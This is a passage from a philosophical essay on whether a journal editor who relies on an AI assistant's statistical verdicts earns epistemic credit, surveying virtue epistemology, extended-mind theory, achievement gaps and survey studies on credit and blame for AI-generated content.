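1. The speaker knows the thing in question.
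2. The speaker asserts it with the intention of sharing that knowledge with the hearer.
3. The hearer understands and shares this intention.
4. The two of them act jointly to bring about what they both intend.

Two friends walking to a restaurant together are acting jointly, but two strangers who happen to be walking to the same restaurant are not, even though each intends to get there. Morris and the passer-by act jointly for perhaps half a minute. He asks a clear question, she tries to give an answer he can follow, and each depends on the other to do their part.

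The truth of Morris's belief is directly attributable to this joint activity, and indirectly to each of them to the extent that they contributed competently. So Morris can deserve some credit even though his own abilities explain very little of why his belief is true. In her dilemma, Lackey assumed that a single standard of credit applies to everyone who knows something, but Greco can keep a strict standard for people who find things out alone and apply a different one to Morris.

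Ólafsson objects that people often learn from others without sharing any intention. If a friend talks endlessly about superhero films, you may end up knowing a lot about them without wanting to. An eavesdropper learns what the speaker didn't mean to share. Even pupils whose teacher tells them that France is in Europe can hardly share the intention to pass on that fact, because they don't yet know what the teacher will say. Greco could reply that hearers need only intend to learn something, but Ólafsson thinks such a weak intention would no longer distinguish transmission from communication in general. Greco could also say that the eavesdropper generates knowledge from what they hear, which seems plausible for the eavesdropper but not for the pupils.

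An AI assistant meets Greco's first two conditions only if it knows things and intends to share them. If it doesn't, nobody transmits the verdict on the manuscript to the editor, who must instead generate the knowledge from the assistant's output. That is harder, because transmission is supposed to spare the hearer the work of establishing something for themselves. The editor in Tested may have done enough of that work, but the editor in New, who behaved much as Morris did, has not. Greco's theory therefore makes credit easier to earn for Morris but not for the editor in New.

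On Greco's account, the hearer earns credit by cooperating with the speaker. Without a shared intention, it is unclear what the editor and the assistant would be cooperating on. This makes it harder to use Ólafsson's cases to argue that shared intentions, and therefore the assistant's lack of them, don't matter.

### Playing for a team

Adam Green's account of knowledge as a team achievement requires less of the members. In a review of Green's book, *The Social Contexts of Intellectual Virtue*, Thurow (2017) compares Morris with a basketball player who receives an incredible pass and makes an easy shot. The passer deserves most of the credit for the basket, but the scorer deserves some for playing their part competently. Morris's part is to listen, watch for signs of bad testimony and believe the answer with the right degree of confidence.

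Under Green's principle, "Credit for us", when someone knows something, the abilities that produced and sustain the belief deserve primary credit for it, or nearly so. Those abilities may all belong to the knower, or some may belong to other agents. Like Sosa's idea of partial credit, this allows Morris to count as knowing, though Green admits that a knower must contribute some minimum of ability and that it is hard to say how much.

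Green also distinguishes three kinds of credit. People get credit for good-making if they bring about what is good about an outcome, credit for participation if they play some part in bringing it about, and credit for possession if the good is legitimately theirs. Morris gets all the credit for possessing his true belief, some for participation and very little for good-making. Green compares him to a football coach whose record includes a game the quarterback won after rejecting every call the coach made.

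Thurow replies that a win on a coach's record need not be the coach's achievement, since the coach could be so bumbling that the players always listen to an assistant coach instead. This seems right, and the editor's four cases support it. The editor has a true belief about the manuscript in all four, so credit for having that belief can't explain why Checked seems so much more of an achievement than New.

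Thurow also objects to credit views generally. Morris may have better knowledge of the tower's location than someone with shaky map-reading skills who worked it out from a map, because Morris's source, a lifelong resident, is more reliable. Yet the map-reader deserves more credit. Likewise, an editor who relies on an excellent assistant may have better knowledge that the claim is unsound than one who correctly judges it unsound from half-remembered statistics. Thurow points out that knowledge could still require some credit. But if the objection is right, an editor who wants to know as well as possible will sometimes have to accept less credit.

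Green's account is also relevant to what the editor tells the authors. In an example of Lackey's, a patient sees one of the most respected oncologists in the area. A very competent colleague reads the test and tells the oncologist that it indicates pancreatic cancer, and the oncologist presents this to the patient as a first-hand judgment. Both doctors are reliable, but a patient who found out would feel cheated and be less sure of the diagnosis. Green's explanation is that when people want to hear from someone who has examined the evidence, anyone who is only passing on a conclusion should say so.

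Authors who read that their statistical test is unsound would naturally assume that the editor had examined it. That is true in Checked, but in New the editor breaks Green's norm by not mentioning the assistant. The norm applies whether or not the assistant is a member of the team, since an editor who got the verdict by tossing a coin would mislead the authors in the same way.

### Colleagues who think together

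Pritchard resists the idea that close collaboration makes knowledge belong to a group. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes three levels of social cognition:

- Socially facilitated cognition: a scientist relies on a colleague's report of how some equipment is calibrated, knowing the colleague's track record and being able to spot an obvious mistake.
- Socially extended cognition: two scientists have worked together so closely for so long that one's thinking becomes part of the process by which the other forms beliefs.
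- Distributed cognition: the success belongs to the team itself, which may know something that none of its members knows.

At the second level, Pritchard argues that the two scientists don't share the credit in the core cases, because the colleague's thinking has become part of the first scientist's own extended process. The resulting knowledge is therefore still the first scientist's, just as a discovery made with a fully integrated telescope belongs to the astronomer.

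K. Brad Wray objects that colleagues, unlike telescopes, are agents, and that when two agents are involved it is natural to divide the credit between them. People divide responsibility too. If one member of a research team falsifies evidence, the others insist that only the culprit is to blame. Pritchard replies that someone who fabricates results does nothing to explain the team's successes, and so was never part of the process that produced them, even if the others thought so.

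This reply works for a colleague whose contribution is entirely fabricated, but less well for an AI assistant that gives 95 correct verdicts out of 100, because the assistant helps to explain the successes. The editor can't treat the assistant as part of their own thinking for the 95 correct verdicts and as an outsider for the other five.

If Pritchard is right, working more closely with an assistant doesn't make the achievement shared. Sharing would require something like the third level, with a group agent that has beliefs of its own. Even for high-energy physics experiments, which involve huge teams with no one person in control, Pritchard thinks that anyone who claims there is a group knower must show why the first two levels can't account for the case. An editor with a chatbot is a much less promising candidate for a group knower.

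### Judging the whole system

Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, is more doubtful that we can always find a person whose ability explains the success. Michaelian identifies three points at which someone who relies on outside resources can contribute: selecting a good resource, combining with it to form a working system, and deciding whether to endorse the output.

The size of these contributions varies widely. A driver on an unfamiliar route may weigh a satnav, a paper map, the passengers' advice and their own sense of direction, and so contribute a great deal. Someone who asks a passer-by the time contributes almost nothing. They would have asked the same person even if that person had been wrong, and would probably have believed the answer, since people are barely better than chance at detecting lies.

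Michaelian thinks the vagueness of Pritchard's weak account can't be fixed, because nothing in the world marks the point at which a contribution becomes significant. Green's principle has a similar problem, because it still requires the human members of the system to deserve a high degree of credit. Michaelian therefore considers a principle called "Credit for us and the machines", which would give credit to everything that contributes. But credit seems to make sense only where there is agency. A whole can be an agent even if its parts are not, and human beings are an example. Still, Michaelian sees no need to add a further agent made up of a person and a machine, because the person can already account for whatever agency explains.

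Michaelian's alternative, *distributed reliabilism*, drops credit and evaluates a belief only by the reliability of the whole process that produced it, including any part that takes place in other people or in machines. Suppose you have been indoors all day and want to know how hot it is outside. You might ask someone who has just come in, or look through the window at a thermometer. Either way, how well founded your resulting belief is depends on how reliable the source is. Sanford Goldberg had already argued that a speaker's thinking is part of the process behind a hearer's belief, and Michaelian says the same about the thermometer's workings.

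This works well for Temp, whose hidden helper adjusts the room to match a broken thermometer. If the thermometer is part of the process, the process is unreliable, and Temp's belief is defective. It doesn't work for Alvin, whose brain lesion reliably gives him correct sums. Michaelian admits this, and he also admits that nobody can say exactly how reliable a process must be to produce knowledge. The suggested response is to stop looking for a boundary between knowledge and other true beliefs, and to say only how reliably a belief was produced.

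If both editors use the same assistant, whether distributed reliabilism treats New and Tested alike depends on where the process begins. An editor at the journal with one good assistant and nine poor ones might pick at random and get the good one. The editor's process is then 97 per cent reliable if it starts with typing the question, but about 64 per cent if it starts with choosing the assistant. So even a theory that does not measure the editor's contribution may need a rule for whether choosing the assistant counts as part of the process.

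If a journal wants only accurate verdicts, the reliability of the whole system may be all that matters. But this theory was designed to work without settling whose success a verdict is, so an editor can't use it to decide whether a verdict was their own success.

### Instrument, witness or something else?

Whether the editor can share the credit with an AI assistant depends partly on what kind of source the assistant is. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, compares three descriptions of such a source.

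On the first description, the editor reads an instrument, as a driver reads a fuel gauge. Instruments don't deserve credit, so any credit belongs to the user alone, for choosing, operating and interpreting the instrument well. Sosa adds that we trust our senses by default but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument, usually a history of correct results. This fits the editor in Tested, who has such a history and treats the verdict almost as a reading. Freiman objects that theories of instruments deal with signs, such as a needle or a green light, and not with the meaning of sentences. Such theories would not cover an explanation that ten readings from one patient are not independent.

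On the second description, the assistant gives testimony, and the editor is in Morris's position. The source would earn most of the credit, and the editor at best a small share. But philosophers usually assume that a testifier intends to tell people something, answers for its truth and can properly be trusted. Freiman argues that an AI meets none of these conditions. Elizabeth Fricker similarly regards automated railway announcements as fake testimony.

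Christopher Green (not Adam Green) disagrees and argues that machines can testify. A belief acquired from a machine may have the same content and epistemic standing as one acquired from a person. The hearer uses the same ability in both cases and notices no difference. Freiman replies that treating machines as testifiers would blur the distinction between human and non-human agents. That may be a good reason not to call the assistant a testifier, but Green's points about the hearer don't depend on what we call the source. They suggest that the editor in New earns the same credit as Morris, however little that is.

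Freiman prefers a third category, *technology-based belief*, in which the source is non-human but the content comes in ordinary language. Freiman proposes it for analysing beliefs, not for assigning credit, and applying it to the editor's credit is awkward. The editor receives a finished conclusion and has little left to do, as with testimony, but there is no other agent to take the rest of the credit, as with an instrument. This seems the best description of New.

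Someone could instead weaken the conditions for being a testifier. An assistant that plans its own work and reports back an hour later is more like a colleague than a fuel gauge is. If it could be a partner in Greco's sense, the editor in New would share a joint achievement with it. But the editor's share of the credit would still reflect only what the editor contributed, and counting the assistant as a partner would change who gets the rest.

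### Where the rest of the credit goes

If an AI can't share the credit, the credit for its part doesn't automatically go to the user, just as Morris wouldn't earn credit for the accuracy of a station sign. The developers have a better claim, because their skill explains why the assistant is good at statistics. They deserve credit for building a reliable source, but much less for the verdict on this manuscript, which they have never seen. In Green's terms, they are a little like a coach who trained a player for this kind of shot but wasn't at the game.

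The training data includes writing by statisticians who correctly explained why repeated measurements are not independent. Freiman thinks the assistant's answer is not the collective testimony of all the people whose writing was used, because they never intended to tell the editor anything. Freiman also worries that calling it their testimony would draw attention away from the companies and engineers accountable for the product. Still, people can get credit, in the sense of attributability, for something they didn't intend, as you get credit for seeing the rain with your own eyesight whether or not you meant to look. But a textbook author normally gets credit for explaining a method, not for every later result reached with it.

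So part of the credit is probably spread thinly over many people, and the rest belongs to nobody. Copyright faces a similar problem. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) say that a generated text has no author if the human input falls below a certain threshold. They recommend that journals acknowledge a language model that contributed substantially to a paper but not list it as an author, because it can't be accountable for the work.

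In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm call the missing credit an achievement gap, in which something good happens at work but nobody has achieved it. It is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. They argue that achievement gaps matter because achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful. A journal that had an AI assistant check every manuscript might publish far fewer statistical errors but have no editor who could claim to have found one.

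In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) finds the thesis ambiguous between a weak version, on which automation may produce the *appearance* of achievement gaps, and a stronger one. The distinction bears on whether the editor's case involves a real gap. If an editor learns which of the assistant's verdicts to distrust and catches ten of its mistakes in a year, the achievement has moved from finding flaws in manuscripts to finding flaws in verdicts. Someone who looked only for the first kind of achievement would wrongly see a gap. In New there is no achievement of the second kind, so the gap is real.

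### Less credit but no less blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that using generative AI reduces the credit people deserve for good results but not the blame they deserve for bad ones. People can deserve blame just for being reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit only if they put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT therefore deserves little credit if it is good, but can deserve plenty of blame if it contains harmful falsehoods.

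Effort and sacrifice have more to do with praise than with attributability. The asymmetry between praise and blame is therefore not unique to AI. A driver gets no praise for stopping at a red light but plenty of blame for driving through it.

A different argument supports an asymmetry in attributability. Suppose the editor in New sends the authors a wrong verdict. The assistant made the mistake, so the editor's abilities explain the verdict no better than they would have explained a correct one. But the editor could have checked and did not, which helps explain why the wrong verdict reached the authors. When the verdict is right, the failure to check explains nothing. The editor is therefore to blame for not checking a wrong verdict, but has done nothing comparable to earn credit for a correct one. The asymmetry disappears in Checked, where the editor did the work.

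AI help can increase what people are answerable for. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and so often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices makes him morally responsible in a class of situations where he wasn't before. Similarly, an editor with no statistical training could excuse missing a statistical error by saying that nobody in their position would have seen it. That excuse is weaker if a good AI assistant was available and the editor didn't use it.

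Reliance can also weaken responsibility. Telakivi and colleagues also describe Jari, who buys a device to improve his memory, but it sometimes feeds him vivid images of events that never happened. Eventually he bases his decisions about what he ought to do on a false picture of his past. They think it would be unfair to demand of people what they can no longer do, but that Jari's responsibility also depends on whether he chose to use the device and knew the risks. An editor who chose an assistant knowing that it made mistakes has little excuse, but an editor has a much better excuse if an employer requires its use and allows two minutes for each manuscript.

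### How people assign credit in surveys

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public also sees the asymmetry. They surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin writes the post without AI, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a model personalised by further training on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much of the credit or blame Robin deserved.

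The table gives the differences in points, with the effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference measured in standard deviations) in brackets. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard model | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
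|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 (0.74) | +14.3 (0.58) | +11.4 (0.67) |
| United States | −24.7 (0.96) | +17.6 (0.68) | +5.5 (0.33)* |
| China | −11.8 (0.59) | +5.1 (0.26)* | −3.1 (0.20)* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6 (0.68) | no data |

Using a standard model clearly reduced the credit Robin got, but did not significantly reduce the blame in any country. Robin also got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one in every condition, including the one without AI, and using AI widened the gap. Earp and colleagues warn that credit and blame were on different scales, which makes direct comparison questionable.

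The study has other limits. A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore. Almost a quarter of the British recruits failed a comprehension check, so the final sample probably understood the technology better than the public does. The question was also about a blog post's benefits to other people. Participants might judge an editor's correct verdict differently, because creativity matters less in a verdict than in a piece of writing.

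Personalisation restored much of the lost credit. Ratings for the personalised model were lower than those for writing without AI in Britain, the United States and China, but the differences were not significant. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* (2025) reports two further studies, in which 774 British participants judged identical paintings. They gave an artist more credit, and stronger claims to authorship and commercial rights, when told that the AI was personalised to that artist. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that people differ in how human-like they take an AI to be, and that these differences are correlated with how they divide credit among the people involved in making a work.

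These surveys measure attitudes and do not show who deserves credit, just as a survey about barn façades does not show what knowledge is. People who withhold credit from Robin because the work looks effortless may be judging how much praise Robin deserves. People who divide credit differently because an AI seems human may be responding to how it talks rather than to what anyone contributed.

The preference for personalised models may have a better basis, depending on what the model learns from the personal data. Suppose the journal trains its assistant on 1,000 of the editor's past decisions, and the assistant catches the flaw because the editor had correctly identified the same mistake many times before. The editor's statistical ability would then help explain why the new verdict is right, even if the editor only read it. If the assistant had learned only to write letters in the editor's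 style, the verdict would sound more like the editor's own, but the editor would deserve no more credit for it.

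## Whether unreflective reliance on an AI earns credit or forfeits it

The editor in Habitual accepts the assistant's ordinary answers without deliberation, as people accept their own memories. This supports the view that the assistant is part of the editor's mind, but it looks careless if the assistant is a machine that sometimes gets things wrong. Clark noted that the more Otto checks his notebook for mistakes, the less it resembles his memory.

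For an AI assistant, the difficulty becomes an argument:

1. The assistant is part of the editor's thinking only if the editor uses it as people use memory, accepting its answers automatically and without attending to it.
2. The assistant sometimes makes mistakes, so a responsible editor scrutinises its answers.
3. Scrutiny turns the assistant back into an instrument, because nobody can scrutinise a tool while using it as they use memory.
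4. So if the assistant is part of the editor's thinking, the editor is not using it responsibly.

The editor could not have reached the verdict alone, so their best claim to full credit was that the assistant's skill might be their own. If the argument is sound, the skill is theirs only if they rely on it in a way that a careful person would avoid.

### When a tool drops out of attention

Philosophers call the use of a tool transparent when the user is so skilled that they stop noticing the tool. Martin Heidegger's example is a carpenter who, while hammering, thinks about the work and not the hammer. Maurice Merleau-Ponty's is a blind person who locates things with a cane without noticing the cane. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, adds the case of blind people who, like Travis, perceive objects through a camera that produces vibrations on their skin. With practice they stop feeling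 the vibrations and simply perceive the objects in front of them. Some can make themselves feel the vibrations again, but then they stop perceiving the objects. This is good evidence that attending to a tool can interfere with using it transparently.

Transparency in this sense is independent of understanding how a tool works. Most people use their phones fluently without knowing how they work, and an engineer may fully understand a machine that is broken and so can't be used fluently.

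Transparent use also differs from automatic endorsement, although the argument puts them together. A birdwatcher may look through binoculars without noticing them and still doubt that the bird is an eagle. The editor in New may read every word of the assistant's answer, wonder how the assistant works, and believe all of it. So drawing people's attention to a tool does not guarantee they will question it.

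Wheeler suspects that people will find it harder to stop noticing an assistant they converse with than one that projects information into their field of view. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots can nonetheless become transparent. After some practice, users stop noticing the text box and the icons, and a fluent reader understands a plain sentence without effort. This ease is interrupted if the chatbot gives an answer that the user can see is false. In 2023 ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, which would surprise anyone who knew that Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519, but someone who didn't know this would keep reading.

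### Why Pritchard thinks intellectual virtues cannot extend

Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, accepts that people's cognitive abilities can extend into technology but denies that their intellectual virtues can.

Some philosophers hold that knowledge always requires reasons the person could give on reflection. On that view, someone who looks things up on a phone needs an independent reason to trust it, such as a record of correct answers. Pritchard points out that these reasons, which are in the person's own head, would then support the knowledge, and the phone would be an instrument. Virtue reliabilists require only cognitive integration, which a person can achieve without reflection. For knowledge gained this way, Pritchard therefore rejects the premise that responsible use requires scrutiny.

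Intellectual virtues differ from abilities because people acquire them only through conscious practice and only if they want the truth. Abilities also tend to be specific, like the ability to do sums in one's head, whereas virtues govern how a person uses their abilities. A conscientious scientist, for example, uses her arithmetic to double-check her data because she cares whether the data are right. Virtues are also active. An observant person such as Sherlock Holmes looks for what matters, which takes more than good eyesight. A virtuous person might happily give up a skill that was no longer useful, but Pritchard thinks they would never willingly give up a virtue.

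Pritchard first considers a parent who is teaching a child to be conscientious. The parent challenges the child whenever she jumps to a conclusion and praises other people for being careful. The child may learn to act carefully, but she doesn't have the virtue until she endorses this way of thinking for herself and cares about the truth. Once she does, her carefulness is mainly her own rather than shared with her parent.

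Pritchard then replaces the parent with a device that a woman carries. When she shows signs of judging too hastily, it prompts her to think again. In time she may respond to the prompts as smoothly as other people respond to their own second thoughts. Pritchard agrees that she would then have an extended ability to avoid hasty judgments. But the ability could be a mere habit in someone who doesn't care about the truth and has never considered whether the habit is a good one.

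If she does come to care about the truth, and decides to keep the device because she has good reason to think it helps, then she has the virtue. But according to Pritchard, she no longer uses the device as she uses her own faculties, because she uses it deliberately and for a reason. It has become an instrument, and her unextended character explains her success almost entirely.

Having a reason to use something probably doesn't make it an instrument in this sense. People choose contact lenses for good reasons and then forget that they are wearing them. Pritchard had also said in 2010 that Alvin, whose brain lesion gives him the answers to sums, could make this process his own by discovering that it was reliable. If reflection can make a process part of someone's cognitive character, it is unclear why it should exclude the warning device. Pritchard could answer that a virtue needs continuing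 endorsement, whereas Alvin has to reflect only once. But even conscientious people don't examine their motives every time they double-check something.

Pritchard's claim about what explains the woman's success is more convincing, because the device only prompts her to think again and she has to find the mistake herself. An editor who adopts an assistant for equally good reasons doesn't necessarily deserve the same credit when it returns a finished verdict. The editor in Checked is therefore much more like the woman than the editor in Tested is, although both editors are conscientious.

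### Students who never question the answer

Pritchard applies the distinction to a student who wears a device that gives her immediate, reliable access to facts. She uses it as naturally as her own memory, so she may know far more than earlier students did. But she never questions the facts it gives her or uses them to investigate anything. Pritchard thinks we would rightly consider her education seriously deficient.

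*Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a talk from April 2026, extends this worry to universities. It predicts that AI will become part of students' own cognitive processes and feel as natural to them as remembering or reasoning. Students will then be less inclined to develop their unaided abilities, which may deteriorate. The talk proposes making virtuous intellectual character the main aim of education. Writing and discussion would matter because they develop that character, and AI would be at most a tool for developing it.

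A university that accepts this prediction can't easily complain that an essay is the AI's work and not the student's, because if the AI is part of how the student thinks, the essay might well be the student's own. The university would have to complain instead that producing the essay has not made the student more careful or curious. Likewise, an editor could deserve credit for many verdicts without becoming a better judge of manuscripts.

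In an interview with the philosopher Aaron James, Pritchard gives a further reason why nobody can hand their intellectual virtues over to a machine. People use high-level "executive" abilities, including the virtues, to decide which lower-level tasks to give to technology, so he says they can't hand over those abilities as well.

This shows at most that the person must keep *some* of the direction. A manager can hire someone to decide which jobs to delegate, and an AI agent can decide which programs to run. The person at the top may have made only one decision, to delegate the rest. Pritchard seems to have this danger in mind, since he titled a paper "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will". An editor who tells an agent to deal with the week's manuscripts is still in charge of the agent, but has very few decisions left to make conscientiously.

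### Wheeler's case for keeping AI in view

Wheeler concludes from the conflict that designers should sometimes avoid making AI that extends people's minds. Designers usually want their products to be transparent, meaning that people can use them without noticing them. The philosopher Alva Noë says that a doorknob may be badly designed if you even notice it. Wheeler thinks this is poor advice for AI because of an experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network could distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures. The researchers then changed the pixels of some car pictures too slightly for people to see, and the network classified them as not showing cars. Designers can train a network on such pictures, but Wheeler suspects that similar mistakes will reappear elsewhere.

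A wearable assistant might classify situations for its user and display the results so smoothly that she stops noticing it. Some of its classifications may differ subtly from hers and change how she treats other people before she realises. If the assistant is part of her mind, these classifications are her own unconscious beliefs, and other people may judge her for them.

Wheeler wants people to notice such technology as they use it, as they would music rather than muzak. The Muzak company played flattened versions of popular tunes in workplaces, calmer when workers were alert and livelier when they were tired, and meant people to hear them without listening. A road sign is closer to what Wheeler wants. Drivers can notice a sign to Edinburgh Castle without stopping, and can also notice if it points the wrong way. Wheeler accepts that if a tool extends the mind only when its use is transparent,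 meaning that the user doesn't attend to the tool itself, then AI designed this way won't extend the user's mind in these cases.

Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, looks for this "sweet spot" in a device that researchers clipped to supermarket trolleys. When shoppers scanned a product, lights showed how far the food had travelled and an emoticon showed how their choices compared with other people's. They said the device didn't disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the emoticon was neutral or negative. Wheeler thinks the slowing down suggests they were in a position to assess the device critically. But the shoppers' second thoughts were about the food, and they checked the alternatives by scanning them with the same device, so they might not have noticed a wrong reading.

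Wheeler's proposal has the same weakness when the AI is a chatbot. The editor in New already sees the assistant's verdict on the screen and believes it anyway. Seeing a verdict gives people the chance to disagree, but they also need some idea of what a wrong answer would look like. Wheeler himself has doubts about making AI more intrusive, because deep learning is so successful that people may ignore calls to interrupt its use, and because its reasons are often too obscure for any interface to display.

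Attending to a resource may also not remove it from someone's mind. Biofeedback equipment can show people their own brain activity while they think. If a resource had to go unnoticed to be part of the mind, parts of the brain would stop being part of the mind whenever their owner watched them on a screen. Wheeler suggests that such people are looking at their brain states and thinking with them at the same time, so the brain states are both visible and transparent. If so, people might also be able to attend to an AI assistant while thinking with it. Smart, Andrada and Clowes go further in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind* and deny that a resource has to be transparent to be part of someone's mind.

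### Saira, Amna and the missing table

In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) reply to Wheeler that people can use AI transparently and responsibly at the same time. They imagine EarSpeak, a device with an earpiece that names the objects in front of its wearer. Saira, who is blind, has used it for a year. At first the stream of words confused her, and she had to stop to work out what was where. Now, if you asked her what was in front of her, she would just say that there is a door.

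Amna has an early version of the device that fails to detect doors. When it is silent, there may be nothing ahead or there may be a closed door, so she has to pay constant attention, and eventually she sends it back. Naeem and Hauser think this need for attention will keep many unreliable tools from ever becoming transparent. In another version of the story, Amna can't return the device, so she adopts a simple rule of believing what it reports but concluding nothing from its silence. After a while she follows the rule without effort, and her way of using the device is reliable even though the device is as faulty as before.

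Saira's device later develops a fault of its own and sometimes misses tables. When she stands in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and hears nothing, she notices the device at once, just as a carpenter notices a hammer when it breaks. Similarly, someone who seems to see a lion in a dark city street will doubt their eyes, even though they weren't monitoring their eyesight until then.

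Naeem and Hauser therefore reject the premise that a responsible user constantly scrutinises the answers. They think it is enough that the user would notice if their way of forming beliefs stopped being reliable. If Saira is a computer engineer, she may develop this sensitivity by studying how EarSpeak works. Otherwise she can do so more slowly, by using the device until its output is thoroughly integrated with her other beliefs. They also deny that transparent use prevents scrutiny, since Saira could inspect EarSpeak's code on a computer while using EarSpeak to find out what is on the screen.

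### Errors that give no warning

EarSpeak might instead miss only one table in 100, identify tables as desks, or fail because a component fluctuates at random. Naeem and Hauser concede that users will find it difficult or impossible to learn when to distrust a device with such faults.

The difficulty is greater with a chatbot because people ask it about so many subjects. Naeem and Hauser compare a cardiologist with Faiza, who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. If a surgical AI suggests cutting an important vein, the cardiologist knows from her training that something is wrong. Faiza knows that the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that the creatures get their energy directly from the sun. But she would have no reason to reject the false answer that they get it by eating certain rocks.

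A person can notice a mistake that is rare, unprecedented or without a pattern if it contradicts something they know, as the silence in Saira's kitchen did. They have no warning only when the mistake fits everything they know. This seriously limits Naeem and Hauser's reply, because people who know enough to catch a wrong answer tend to need the assistant least. In a stranger's kitchen, Saira would not know enough to recognize the fault from the silence, but she would discover it when she walked into the table. An editor who believes a fluent but false statistical objection may never discover the error.

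When mistakes are rare, it is also harder to learn what to look out for. Suppose one in 100 of the editor's 500 verdicts a year is wrong, instead of one in 20. Referees who check a fifth of the manuscripts will then find only about one mistake a year, too few to reveal any pattern.

Naeem and Hauser suggest that an AI could report how confident it is, or shut down at the first sign of trouble instead of offering its best guess, and that experts could be the ones to use expert systems. They also recommend that an AI prone to many subtle errors make itself noticeable while people are using it. This concedes a good deal to Wheeler, since subtle errors are the ones an editor without statistical training has to worry about. Even if the assistant were noticeable, that editor would still not know which of its answers was wrong.

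Their hardest case is a stop sign that someone has altered slightly so that a driver's AI reads it as giving right of way. The driver is as likely to meet a right-of-way sign as a stop sign, so the AI's reading doesn't seem wrong. Naeem and Hauser reply that a reliable process may sometimes fail, that the law should stop people tampering with signs, and that nobody can reasonably expect drivers to detect every trick. They are surely right that the driver is not to blame. But a person can be blameless for a false belief even if their abilities do little to explain why their other beliefs are true. An editor who had no way of noticing a mistake may be equally blameless, but their abilities will still explain very little about why the other verdicts were right.

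### Extension by degrees

Schwengerer (2020), in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, rejects the premise that a tool can extend the mind only if its user automatically endorses the information it provides. The argument concerns Google Search and starts from Richard Heersmink's idea of online intellectual virtues, which are ordinary virtues such as open-mindedness and carefulness combined with knowledge of how the Internet works. For example, a careful user knows that companies try to push their pages up the rankings, and so looks beyond the first result.

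Gotto works in a museum and has a bad memory. When visitors mention a historical event, he searches for it on his phone and repeats what the first website says. He seems to meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind, since he always has the phone and never questions it, but he is not a virtuous user. Sgotto has the same job and bad memory, but he compares the results, chooses the most promising website and answers more slowly. He is virtuous, but on Clark and Chalmers's account his search results are not part of his mind.

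Schwengerer argues that Gotto should scrutinise the Web, even if it works as his memory, because outsiders can tamper with it much more easily than with a brain. This is his answer to the objection that nobody expects virtuous people to scrutinise their own memories. Someone could write the address of a new Greek restaurant in Otto's notebook in a few seconds, and he would go there without suspecting anything. Planting a belief in Inga's head would take far more work. A careful person allows for this difference, even if the notebook and the brain do the same job.

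Schwengerer's solution is to treat extension as a matter of degree. Heersmink distinguishes eight dimensions along which a person can integrate a tool, and Sgotto does well on some and badly on others.

| Dimension | What it measures | Sgotto's use of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | The directions in which information passes between person and tool | Mostly one way |
| Reliability | How often the person uses the tool | High |
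| Durability | How lasting the relationship is | High |
| Trust | How far the person takes the information to be correct | Low |
| Procedural transparency | How effortlessly the person uses the tool | Low |
| Informational transparency | How effortlessly the person understands the information | Not very high |
| Individualisation | How far the tool is tailored to the person | Some, depending on Google's settings |
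| Transformation | How far using the tool changes the person's abilities | Some |

Sgotto can therefore be careful and still have integrated the Web to a considerable degree. Treating integration as a matter of degree describes people's habits better than a strict choice between tool and mind, but it is less helpful for assigning credit, because none of the eight dimensions measures whether the answers are true or whether the person could tell if they were. "Reliability" here means only frequent use. The editor could score highly on most of the dimensions with a heavily personalised assistant that was very bad at statistics.

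Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, doubt that high scores on other dimensions of integration can make up for a lack of trust. Individualisation counts towards integration, but personalised search results may give people a biased view of a subject. Ease of use also counts, but people tend to judge a statement true because it is easy to process. The original conflict can therefore arise again on other dimensions, because the features that integrate a tool with its user may also make the user's beliefs worse.

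### Scrutiny first and trust afterwards

Smart and Clowes think virtue and automatic endorsement are compatible because they can come at different times. A person first investigates whether a system is reliable for a certain purpose and, if it is, can accept its answers automatically from then on. People treat friends in much the same way. They learn whom to trust with what, and then don't monitor a trusted friend's every move. On this view, scrutinizing every answer suggests that trust hasn't formed yet or is about to end.

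Smart and Clowes also question whether the Internet is dangerous enough to require constant vigilance. Google returned correct answers to all ten history questions they tried, though they admit such a small test proves little. Critics often cite a creationist answer that Google once returned to a question about what happened to the dinosaurs. When Smart and Clowes asked the same question in October 2020, they got a conventional answer about an extinction 65.5 million years ago.

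Their proposal describes an editor in Tested who stops asking questions after the 200 cases. If the assistant got all 200 right, and they were a fair sample of the manuscripts to come, the editor could be 95 per cent confident that it would be wrong less than about 1.5 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to trust it. But the test doesn't show which future verdicts will be wrong, and its results may not apply to a new version of the assistant. Smart and Clowes recognise the second problem. They say that, ideally, someone would check online systems periodically, and that automatic endorsement is a poor basis for knowledge if a system's reliability varies.

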